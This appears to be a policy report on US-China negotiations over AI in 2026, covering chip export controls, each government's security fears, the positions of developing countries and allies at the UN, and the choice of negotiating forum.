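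American officials who think China got the better of earlier agreements on trade and hacking are wary of making one on AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that even at Anthropic, which favours talks, some people worry that Beijing could use its position as the weaker party to constrain American companies just as they are about to succeed. The record gives these concerns some support. Xi promised in 2015 that China would not hack American companies for commercial gain, and by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the promise.

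China makes the same complaint. In May 2025, just after trade talks in Geneva produced a truce, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the warning undermined the Geneva consensus and interfered with Chinese companies' use of Chinese chips inside China. The department softened its announcement, but the ministry said the substance had not changed. Then, in November 2026, Washington announced new chip rules three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

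Either government can feel cheated even if the other has not cheated. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) observes that several informal deals collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what they had agreed to. The fear of being cheated passes every part of the test, and each government would accept being bound by a remedy: a written agreement that states exactly what each side must do, by when, and what the other may do if it fails.

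### Containment through export controls

Chinese officials say that the United States uses national security as a pretext for holding back their country. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) that China regards American export controls, investment screening and blacklists as efforts to contain its AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China its "legitimate right to technological progress".

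The chip rules of November 2026 gave this view new support. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips according to the Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its more advanced chips according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The figures are compatible because Nvidia's newest chips do more than twice the work. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips comparable to the H100 to train its V3 model in 2024, so the limit is well below what a leading Chinese laboratory needed even then.

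The rules also require licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The Commerce Department had earlier told companies that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, as WilmerHale points out, so these data centres may have done nothing wrong when they signed their contracts.

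An American official could reply that the rules are narrower than containment. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the department will consider applications case by case, and the rules exempt the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rules may also not be part of a long-term plan. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, attributes them to domestic pressure and power struggles between departments.

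But the rules would leave China short of computing power whether they came from a plan or a scandal, and American leaders have said repeatedly that they want to keep China behind. China's fear is reasonable, and its heavy spending to replace American chips shows that the fear is sincere.

China cannot consistently object to export controls in general, because it uses them too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic devices need, and this also cut supplies to other countries. Beijing could still object to controls that keep growing, and Xiao proposes that each government define its sensitive areas clearly and stop expanding them. The truce of October 2025 offers a precedent. China paused its newest restrictions on rare earths for a year, and the United States paused an expansion of its export blacklist.

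### Whether the controls work

If the controls do little for American security, Washington could relax them to reduce China's fear without giving up much. Sebastian Mallaby, author of a book about Google DeepMind, returned from a visit to China convinced that the controls have failed and that the two countries should negotiate on AI safety instead, according to The Wire China. Fudan University cites figures that support his view of the controls. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, and Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

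On the other side, the heads of Chinese laboratories complain that they lack computing power, and Chinese companies would not bother to rent or smuggle American chips if their own were good enough. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is ambiguous evidence. The model almost matched its American rivals, which looks like a failure of the controls. But if the White House is right that Moonshot used restricted chips, the model shows that the controls can be evaded and is little evidence of what China could do without American technology.

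Arena scores also don't reflect all the uses of computing power. A company short of chips may train an excellent model but be unable to serve many customers or run many experiments at once. The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI and made it more expensive without creating a gap that China can't close. They have also given Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from Huawei. A delay of some months is much more valuable to the United States if it uses the time to repair its power grid's software than if it just waits for China to catch up.

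### Why China has bought so few H200s

The United States has offered China better chips since January 2026, but China has bought few of them. Bessent attributes the "paucity" of orders to China's wish to build its own chips. Fudan University gives more weight to the American terms. The US government takes a share of the sales revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which has raised Chinese fears that someone could tamper with them there.

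Those fears have some basis. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed surveillance tools in it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors.

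Other conditions make the supply of chips unreliable. The rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China to half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, and requires sellers to show that exports would not delay American orders. A Chinese company that built its business on H200s could lose its supply if American demand changed.

Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips abroad in large numbers, so they cannot all regard Nvidia's hardware as too dangerous to use. But renting chips in a Malaysian data centre avoids the risk that a chip installed in China might shut down a hospital. The rentals also suggest that companies want computing power more than their government wants them to have it from American suppliers. If orders stayed low after Washington dropped the revenue share and the testing in transit, Bessent's explanation would look much stronger.

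The weak demand is good evidence that the Chinese government sincerely fears dependence, because the government is giving up computing power that Chinese companies need. It also means that offering more H200s on the present terms would do little to address that fear.

### A permanent gap, and whether China wants general AI

Some people in Washington and Silicon Valley expect the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) to improve itself so quickly that nobody can catch up with its makers. Trump says "whoever wins SI wins". If he is right, a country that comes second may stay second permanently. Chinese leaders have often warned that countries that fall behind get beaten, a saying that recalls China's defeats by industrial powers in the 19th century.

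But much of what Chinese commentators say suggests that they do not expect China to stay behind. A Global Times commentary in July said that America's "panic makes sense" because Chinese models had become so good. Asia Times (2026) quotes Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, who thinks China's greatest advantage is having more factories and industries in which to use AI, rather than building the largest model.

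Analysts disagree about whether Zhu is describing a choice or making the best of a constraint. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, believes it is a choice, and says that the Chinese see "multiple races" where Americans see one. Remler blames a shortage of computing power. Money may matter as much as chips, since private investment in AI is about 23 times higher in the United States than in China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI was worth about $800 billion, compared with about $20 billion for leading publicly listed Chinese AI companies.

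Chinese companies and the Chinese state probably differ in how much they want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that his company's goal is AGI, so at least one leading laboratory would use more chips to pursue it. Beijing has stronger reasons to favour using AI in factories, which brings growth and doesn't depend on getting ahead of the Americans. If China suddenly had many more chips, their use would help show which the state prefers, since a government that had chosen applications would still direct most of the computing power to them. Meanwhile, American negotiators should not assume that China is uninterested in AGI and would give it up for little in return.

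China has reason to fear permanent inferiority in AI, but it can't reasonably expect a guarantee of equality. Washington would have to hold American companies back until China caught up, and China would not do the same if it were ahead. The United States could instead promise to limit how it uses a lead, for example by never using AI to disable China's nuclear deterrent. China could make the same promise, though neither country could easily check that the other was keeping it.

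### Safety talks as a trap

Jake Sullivan has said that Chinese officials see American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. That is an American's account, but Chinese commentators have expressed the same fear. Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, wrote in Asia Times that Washington wanted to use the September talks to write global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Such critics can cite Bessent, who said, according to Fudan University, that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

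Trump suspects China of the same thing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying of the Chinese that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading". Each government believes the other brings up safety to slow it down. The American suspicion is a little easier to support, because a limit on the most advanced models would restrain American companies first. But a limit could also preserve the American lead, so the Chinese suspicion is reasonable too.

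There is evidence that Beijing's fear has weakened. Before the September summit, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a front-page article urging the two countries to make AI "a new frontier" for cooperation, according to Mint's *Trump and Xi may not resolve their AI rivalry*. If Beijing still saw any talks as a trap, it probably would not have promoted them so prominently.

The more specific worry is that talks could be used to gather secrets. A government that explains how a model failed a safety test also reveals what the model can do. Washington has the same worry, since American authorities reportedly believe Chinese intelligence recruited the businesswoman with whom Huang had the affair, a claim China rejects. Bessent expects the two sides to share testing methods, which reveals less than sharing results and would let each side test its own models at home. A promise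 not to use what is said in the talks to justify trade restrictions would address the rest of the fear.

### Shut out of the strongest models

OpenAI has blocked developers in China from connecting to its models since July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership. When Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026, many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", Remler told the Los Angeles Times. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

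China has a weak case for commercial access because it keeps most foreign chatbots from its own public and says it can do without the largest models. US caution also extends beyond China. The Trump administration kept Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 off the market while it assessed their risks, according to Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*.

China has a much better case on defence. A model that finds thousands of unknown software flaws lets its American users repair their systems while Chinese banks and hospitals, which often run the same software, remain exposed. *Before parity* proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a model passes an agreed level of capability, with China committed to the same restraint if it moves ahead. If developers used the period to give repairs to software makers everywhere, China would be safer without having the model. American intelligence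 agencies would lose some flaws they might have exploited, as would China's agencies when a Chinese model led.

### Fears they share

In Geneva in 2024, the Americans worried about losing control of AI and the Chinese called the danger academic. But in September 2026, Xi told Trump at the White House that AI must always remain "under human control", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. The same article reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and had called warnings of catastrophe a "hoax". After Shenzhen, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

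Xi's words are weaker evidence of a change than they seem, because China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for human control in October 2023. Technical and security documents are better evidence. In 2025 an official Chinese committee added preventing loss of control to the principles of its AI safety framework, and that November Xiao listed existential risk among the subjects the two countries must discuss. Sullivan now thinks that China's urgency has risen. Action that requires a sacrifice is still scarce. Washington has delayed American products over their risks despite Trump's words, but there is no well-known case of Beijing holding back a leading Chinese model because it might escape control.

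Both governments also fear misuse by criminals and terrorists. Caixin Global (2026) lists it among their shared concerns, along with cyberattacks and the spread of dangerous models. In May Bessent said the purpose of a proposed protocol was to keep models from "non-state actors", which let both governments discuss AI without discussing limits on themselves. They will probably disagree about open models. Once a company has published a model, nobody can take it back from terrorists who have downloaded it, but Chinese companies have won users abroad by publishing their models. A general ban on publishing them would therefore look to Beijing like containment. Testing models for a short list of dangerous abilities before publication would be fairer, provided that American companies also tested theirs.

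The fear that someone will mistake an accident for an attack is the easiest to address, because a mistaken retaliation would hurt both sides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials trace 100 serious break-ins to China, of which 50 are accidents, 30 are crimes and 20 are state attacks. With no other information, each break-in has a 20% chance of being a state attack. If China promptly warns of 45 of the accidents, that chance rises to 36% for the other break-ins, because 20 of the remaining 55 are state attacks. An unreported incident is therefore more suspicious once a channel exists, so each side needs to know which incidents the other has promised to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A state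 could also report an attack as an accident, so a warning should come with help in stopping the damage.

| Concern | Evidence that the government holds it | Verdict | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Chinese military use | Costly chip controls, though with licensed sales | Legitimate, but keeping China's forces behind fails the same-rule test | Written rule on human involvement in major operations |
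| Chinese surveillance | Blacklisting of Chinese companies | Legitimate as a security concern only where it reaches abroad | Mutual promise not to monitor people on the other's territory |
| Copying of models | White House memo, accusations against six companies | Partly legitimate; much of the harm is commercial | Shared definition of improper copying |
| Chip smuggling | Prosecutions | Depends on the case for the controls | Enforcement by Washington, more legal sales |
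| Cyberattacks | Warnings about Chinese state hackers | Legitimate | Mutual restraint, judged by a fall in intrusions |
| A deal that China evades | Complaints about earlier agreements | Legitimate, and China shares it | Precise written duties and agreed responses to a breach |
| **China** | | | |
| Containment | Spending on Chinese chips, few H200 orders | Legitimate, but a demand to end all controls fails the same-rule test | Controls with a fixed scope, mutual pauses |
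| A permanent gap | Mixed; many commentators expect to do well | Reasonable fear, but guaranteed equality fails the same-rule test | Mutual limits on how a leader uses its lead |
| Talks as a trap or a source of secrets | Officials' reactions in 2024, commentary since | Legitimate, though probably weaker than in 2024 | No use of the talks to justify trade curbs; share methods before results |
| Exclusion from the strongest models | Reactions to Mythos | Weak for commercial access, legitimate for defence | Time and software repairs for defenders before wide release |
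| **Both** | | | |
| Loss of control | American delays to models, Chinese safety framework | Legitimate | Exchange of testing methods |
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Statements by both governments | Legitimate | Equal tests before models are published |
| Accidents mistaken for attacks | Agreement to set up an incident channel | Legitimate | Agreed list of incidents to report |

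## What states outside the two leading AI powers want

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model, so their citizens will mainly use AI from the United States or China. Their governments fear depending on suppliers and rules they cannot influence, but disagree about the remedy. Developing countries mostly ask for computing power, skills and a part in making the rules. American allies want to keep buying American technology and to regulate it as they see fit. Russia wants the UN to help spread civilian AI but opposes new limits on military AI.

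### Developing countries

A country needs data centres with advanced chips to train large models or run them for many users. Researchers at Oxford University found such data centres in only about 30 countries in 2025, and American and Chinese companies ran most of them. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs of July's Global Dialogue concluded that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can benefit from AI, and that countries need "capacity, not access alone". A health ministry that subscribes to a foreign chatbot has access, but to have capacity it would also need staff who can test the chatbot's advice in local languages and switch to another supplier if the advice is bad.

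Dependence on a foreign supplier can hurt a country that has no part in the dispute. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy from its email and data because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the company, which is partly Russian-owned. India had imposed none. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court. An AI company could cut off a hospital in the same way.

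The American chip rules of November 2026 create a similar problem. Washington wants to keep advanced chips from serving Chinese customers, but Brazil now needs American consent even for a data centre that would serve only its own universities. China is another possible source of technology, and according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, it wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. But buying from Huawei would still leave Brazil with a foreign supplier.

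Developing countries also object to rules written without them. In February 2026 Uruguay, speaking for the bloc known as the Group of 77 and China, called for international frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Asked at a Geneva summit in July how the UN could offer developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table", Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, replied that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

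A seat in negotiations may not bring a country much influence. Stokel-Walker argues that technical standards could matter more than treaties, because the people who write the tests decide what counts as safe. A state-backed Chinese academy leads work at the UN's International Telecommunication Union on a system for testing large models. A small country can vote in the General Assembly by sending one diplomat, but to influence a standard it needs engineers who can attend technical meetings for years. Even the larger UN meetings are expensive to attend. Rowan (2026) reports in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* that Zambia abstained on a Russian resolution about AI in November because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue.

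Safety duties could cost poor countries far more, relative to their income, than rich ones. In a hypothetical agreement that requires every country to run an AI testing institute costing $20 million a year, the institute would cost 0.001% of a $2 trillion economy but 0.2% of a $10 billion economy. The Global Digital Justice Forum (2026), a civil society group, therefore wants AI governance to follow the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The principle comes from environmental negotiations, where all countries accept some responsibility but richer ones, which did more to cause the problem, take on more of the work.

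This claim passes the legitimacy test if a country's duties depend on what its companies do. A country with no large models would then have few duties, but more if its companies began to train them. The claim is much weaker if duties depend on whether a country calls itself developing, because China could then ask for lighter duties than Belgium, and an AI company could avoid testing by moving to an exempt country. Rich states could also set up funds to pay for compliance. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence, which works under the UN's Internet Governance Forum, wants developing countries to share in decisions about such financing, according to CADE's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls for implementation-focused UN AI governance process*.

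### What the UN consultation showed

Before the Global Dialogue, the UN asked governments, companies, academics and civil society for written views and received more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the UN's opening announcement, which IT-Online published. This suggests a frontier state seeking wide support at the UN for safety rules should also offer help with capacity-building.

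It would be wrong to conclude that governments care less about safety than everyone else does. The form, which OECD (2026) reproduced in its own submission, asked each respondent to choose up to four of seven themes for urgent action. A theme can therefore come first because slightly more respondents chose it, even if nearly all of them chose safety too. Here is an example with invented numbers:

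| | Chose capacity-building | Chose safety |
|---|---|---|
| 100 governments | 80 | 70 |
| 100 universities | 50 | 60 |

The governments put capacity-building first and the universities put safety first, but a larger share of the governments chose safety.

The count also doesn't measure how strongly respondents felt about a theme or what they would give up for it. Respondents gave up nothing by choosing a theme, and a government that hopes for aid has good reason to choose capacity-building. The theme "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is broad enough to cover both an AI system that escapes control and welfare software that wrongly refuses people benefits, so two respondents who chose it may have wanted quite different rules.

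Respondents also selected themselves, so the totals do not measure world opinion. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, asked in its submission for industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". GSA (2026), a civil society alliance from developing countries, wanted the UN to distinguish groups like itself from companies, which have more power and better access. GSA also asked for financing and capacity-building, so governments are not the only ones seeking them.

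The UN's announcement describes the wish to continue the process as an area of consensus, citing more than 500 submissions that called for this, or about a third of the total. The others may have agreed without saying so, but the figure does not show this. The United States, for one, had told the General Assembly in February that the Global Dialogue overstepped the UN's mandate.

### Europe and other American partners

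European governments rely heavily on American companies for cloud computing and for the strongest AI models. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States put sanctions on him, although Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court. The case alarmed European officials because their own ministries use the same services. Even before the case became public, the European Union was worried about relying on foreign computing power, and in February 2025 it had announced a plan to raise €20 billion for large AI data centres.

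The EU also wants to regulate AI in its own market. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that sells AI there, wherever the company is based. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. EU officials could therefore reasonably fear that Europe would lose its supply of chips if they enforced European law against an American AI company.

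The right to regulate a home market passes the same-rule test fairly easily, since European companies already obey American law when they sell in the United States. Americans can object that the EU's rules affect them too. A company may find it cheaper to build one product for everyone than a separate one for Europe, so Americans end up using AI designed to meet EU rules. Stokel-Walker quotes Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the ITU, who thinks "national frameworks applied globally" are what remains when binding global agreements are out of reach. The EU could reduce the American concern by applying its duties only to what companies offer in Europe, but companies could still choose to build a single product.

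American chip rules have affected US partners several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy. The limits exempted 18 partners but covered 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland. The European Commission complained, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. In August 2025 Washington withdrew the standing permission that let South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix send American equipment to their plants in China. It later gave them approval for one year at a time.

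China can hurt these countries too. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's plants in China, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. So it makes sense for the Dutch to seek continuing talks with China on export controls while they cooperate with the American ones.

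The United States could address much of its allies' concern without ending export controls if it promised to notify and consult them before imposing new ones. Many allies could accept the same duty for their own exports. The Netherlands, for example, could promise to consult its partners before restricting exports of ASML's machines. Washington would want an exception for emergencies, because a long notice period gives smugglers time to stock up.

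American allies sometimes vote against Washington on AI at the UN. Most of them voted in February for the scientific panel on AI that the United States opposed, according to WTOP News' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In November they joined the United States in opposing the Russian draft, which also supports the panel and the Global Dialogue. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft would influence a separate UN process before governments had properly discussed it.

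Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy to the UN, called such objections pretexts and said they came up most clearly in talks about sharing technology. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the draft as opposing the monopolisation of AI and calling for wider access in developing countries. Some Western governments may dislike those aims, but since the allies voted for the panel, they are unlikely to reject all UN involvement in AI.

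### What the votes show

General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but they require governments to take sides in public. Committees vote on them before the full Assembly does. The First Committee handles disarmament, and the Second handles the economy and development. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the figures for the two votes in December 2025.

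| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Human control of nuclear command, Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | The same five, Argentina, Central African Republic, France, United Kingdom |
| Scientific panel on AI, Assembly, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |
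| Russia's draft on civilian AI, Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 (Russian media say 42) | United States, EU members, Japan, Paraguay and others |

The latest votes on weapons took place in the First Committee in October 2026. South Korea and the Netherlands won the support of 171 states for their resolution on military AI, which now provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible use, according to Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. A separate resolution on weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention received 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

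These majorities are large partly because the resolutions ask for little. In December 2025, for example, states that supported the military AI resolution agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva. In November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered a more demanding step, negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing this. About 100 countries favoured binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention works by consensus, a few opponents were enough to prevent negotiations. It has only 128 parties, so the fall from 163 to 100 does not mean that 63 states changed their minds.

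Nearly 130 governments agreed in September on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. In November, governments gave experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A state may vote against a resolution because it objects to the wording or the forum rather than the aim. France, Britain and the United States voted against the nuclear resolution, although France and Britain had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and the United States had made the Lima pledge with China. The text applied "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which may have deterred states that plan to keep theirs. Votes also change with governments. In 2024 only Russia and North Korea opposed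 the first military AI resolution, and the United States joined them a year later under Trump.

Neither rich nor developing countries vote as a bloc on AI. In October's First Committee debate, both the EU and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, insisted on human control over weapons that use AI. Pakistan warned that armies were already using AI to identify targets, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. But India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Paraguay has sided with the United States on civilian AI while Brazil backed the Russian draft.

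### Why Russia opposes limits on military AI

Russia has opposed every General Assembly resolution on military AI. When Secretary-General António Guterres collected governments' views for his 2025 report on the subject, Russia wrote that existing international law was sufficient and that the expert group on autonomous weapons was the right place for discussion. The Netherlands also based its position on existing law but wanted more international work on how to apply it. Russia's UN envoy has since said he sees no reason for further limits, according to 72news' *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

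Russia's complaint about forums is partly reasonable. The Netherlands did not invite Russia to the first summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague in 2023, and a state can fairly refuse to accept rules made at meetings it was not invited to. The weapons convention, which Russia itself had recommended, should meet that concern, because Russia is a party and can block any decision there. Yet Russia opposed treaty negotiations there too, and its opposition weakened November's outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

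Russia's preference for existing law is also selective, since in the same October debate it promoted a draft on cybersecurity that favours a binding treaty based on national sovereignty. Its position more likely reflects its war in Ukraine, where both armies use drones that can find or follow targets with some autonomy. Western sanctions make it harder for Russia to buy advanced chips, and it may fear losing cheap weapons that it can already make.

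That fear is plausible, and Russia could claim to pass the same-rule test because Ukraine's drones would also remain free of new limits. But Russia has not explained why requiring human control would make it less secure if its enemies had to follow the same rule. A better objection would be that compliance is hard to check, which other states could try to address. The United States objects for a different reason. It told the First Committee that the UN was not the right place to discuss what it calls military superintelligence, but in his talks with Xi, Trump has accepted human involvement in major operations.

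### A right of access to advanced AI

States that fear exclusion sometimes describe access to advanced AI as a right. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent because it recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy for members that do not seek nuclear weapons. But the treaty did not settle which technologies suppliers had to share. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries then formed a group to restrict nuclear sales. Iran and the United States later disputed whether the right included enriching uranium.

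A general right to AI would cause similar disputes, and the answer depends on what a country actually asks for.

| Demand | Would the country accept the same rule? | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the strongest model | Probably not if its own company had built it | Less safe, because criminals could obtain a copy and nobody could recall it |
| No cut-off of services it has paid for without notice and a stated reason | Yes, if it applied this to its own exports | Little change, provided suppliers can act quickly against misuse |
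| Repairs for software flaws that strong models find | Yes | Safer, since many countries run the same software |

Only the first demand clearly fails the legitimacy test. A supplier can avoid the risk of copies by letting foreigners use a model over the internet, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw access, but this gives the supplier the control that its customers fear. The two sides could agree in advance which kinds of misuse justify an immediate cut-off and which require a warning first. A country could also keep a weaker model on its own computers, so its hospitals would still have something to use if the foreign service stopped.

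### Digital sovereignty

Governments mean different things by "digital sovereignty". Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, defined it as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Europeans usually mean the ability to keep essential services running if an American supplier withdraws. In Russia the idea is closely tied to control of the domestic internet, which a 2019 law allows the authorities to cut off from the rest of the world.

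The fear behind Jia's definition is plausible, given the American warning in 2025 about using Huawei's AI chips. His remedy passes the same-rule test if China also lets other countries choose American AI without punishing them. But the choice he describes belongs to governments, and Chinese citizens don't have it because China keeps most foreign chatbots from its public.

The legitimacy test compares one state's security with another's, so it can miss domestic repression. A government that uses AI to find and arrest its critics may not make any other country less safe, and it may be willing to accept a rule that lets every government do the same.

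Negotiators can partly close this gap by asking how each measure protects the country from the foreign danger the government fears. Suppose a government fears that a foreign company will cut off the AI in its hospitals or read patients' records. A backup model inside the country would address the cut-off, and keeping the records at home would make them harder for the company to read. Giving the police a list of what people ask the AI would do neither. The government may offer another reason for the list, such as catching terrorists, but it would have to defend that reason separately.

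The United States has cited the risk of repression in opposing a UN role in AI. Its representative Lauren Lovelace told the General Assembly in February that authoritarian governments might use international bodies to impose "controlled surveillance societies". That risk is real where such a body sets rules or distributes surveillance technology, but it was a weak argument against the UN's scientific panel, which assesses research.

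Governments have already accepted some language that could limit abuse. According to 72news, even Russia's draft calls for human rights protection whenever people use AI. Countries that provide chips or training could build on this by offering to train judges and data protection officials. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* similarly recommends that capacity-building cover human rights as well as technical skills. If a government accepted the chips but refused any independent check on how its police used them, other states would have good reason to doubt that foreign control was its only concern.

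## Choosing the forum, the partners and the order of subjects

Before anyone bargains over terms, somebody has to decide which governments to invite, whose draft they will discuss, what its main words mean and which subject comes first. The negotiation scholars David Lax and James Sebenius call these decisions the setup, and argue in *3-D Negotiation* (2006) that they can matter more than bargaining skill.

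For example, the day after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker persuaded the Soviet foreign minister to join him in condemning the invasion. Iraq had long bought Soviet weapons, so the joint condemnation showed other governments that it had lost its most powerful backer, which made opposing it less risky. In November the UN Security Council authorised force by 12 votes to 2.

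A government that wants a common rule on testing AI models also has to choose whom to approach first. It may have a draft and a dozen supporters within months if it starts with its allies, but China may see the finished text as another attempt to contain it. Starting with China may mean waiting years for a draft.

### Comparing the forums

| Forum | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Who can block |
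|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two governments | Days to months | Little outside the pair | Whatever each side brings | Either one |
| Small group, such as the G7 | Months | Members only | High if members host leading companies | Usually any member |
| Summit with a voluntary statement | About a year to prepare | Depends on the guest list | High if companies attend | Nobody, but anyone can refuse to sign |
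| UN General Assembly | Years for a new process | Highest | Uneven | No single state, but its votes do not bind |
| UN body that works by consensus | Often a decade or more | High | Government specialists | Any party |

The US and China began talks on AI much faster than the UN did. Trump and Xi decided in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), and their officials took four months to begin. Bessent proposed an incident channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Beijing did not say at the time whether it would accept, but the White House announced five days later that both sides had agreed. UN members called for a global dialogue on AI in September 2024, settled the arrangements in August 2025 and first met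 in July 2026.

The UN has the advantage that everyone can attend. Governments that had no part in an agreement have less reason to respect it, and a rival can court them. The Next Web (2026) observes that nobody consulted developing countries about the G7's "trusted partner" framework for AI, while China was working through the UN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of emerging economies. A small group can reduce this problem by letting others join later on terms they can accept. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987. Nearly every state eventually joined, partly because members restricted trade with outsiders and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

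Wide attendance doesn't guarantee that the right experts come. July's UN meeting in Geneva brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). But Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that the leaders of the American frontier laboratories were absent. Without them, delegates could still discuss who lacked access to AI, but they had fewer people to ask what the strongest models could do.

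A frontier state can also block an agreement in practice even without a veto. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States was alone in Geneva in pushing back against calls for multilateral governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The other governments could still talk, but they cannot regulate the development of American models without US cooperation. This is a good reason to settle limits on frontier models between Washington and Beijing first, and to use the UN for subjects on which many governments have something to contribute, such as reporting incidents or training officials.

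China uses both bilateral talks with the United States and the UN. Guo Jiakun called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI and in the same answer asked for a central UN role, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If Beijing is dissatisfied with one forum, it can put more effort into the other.

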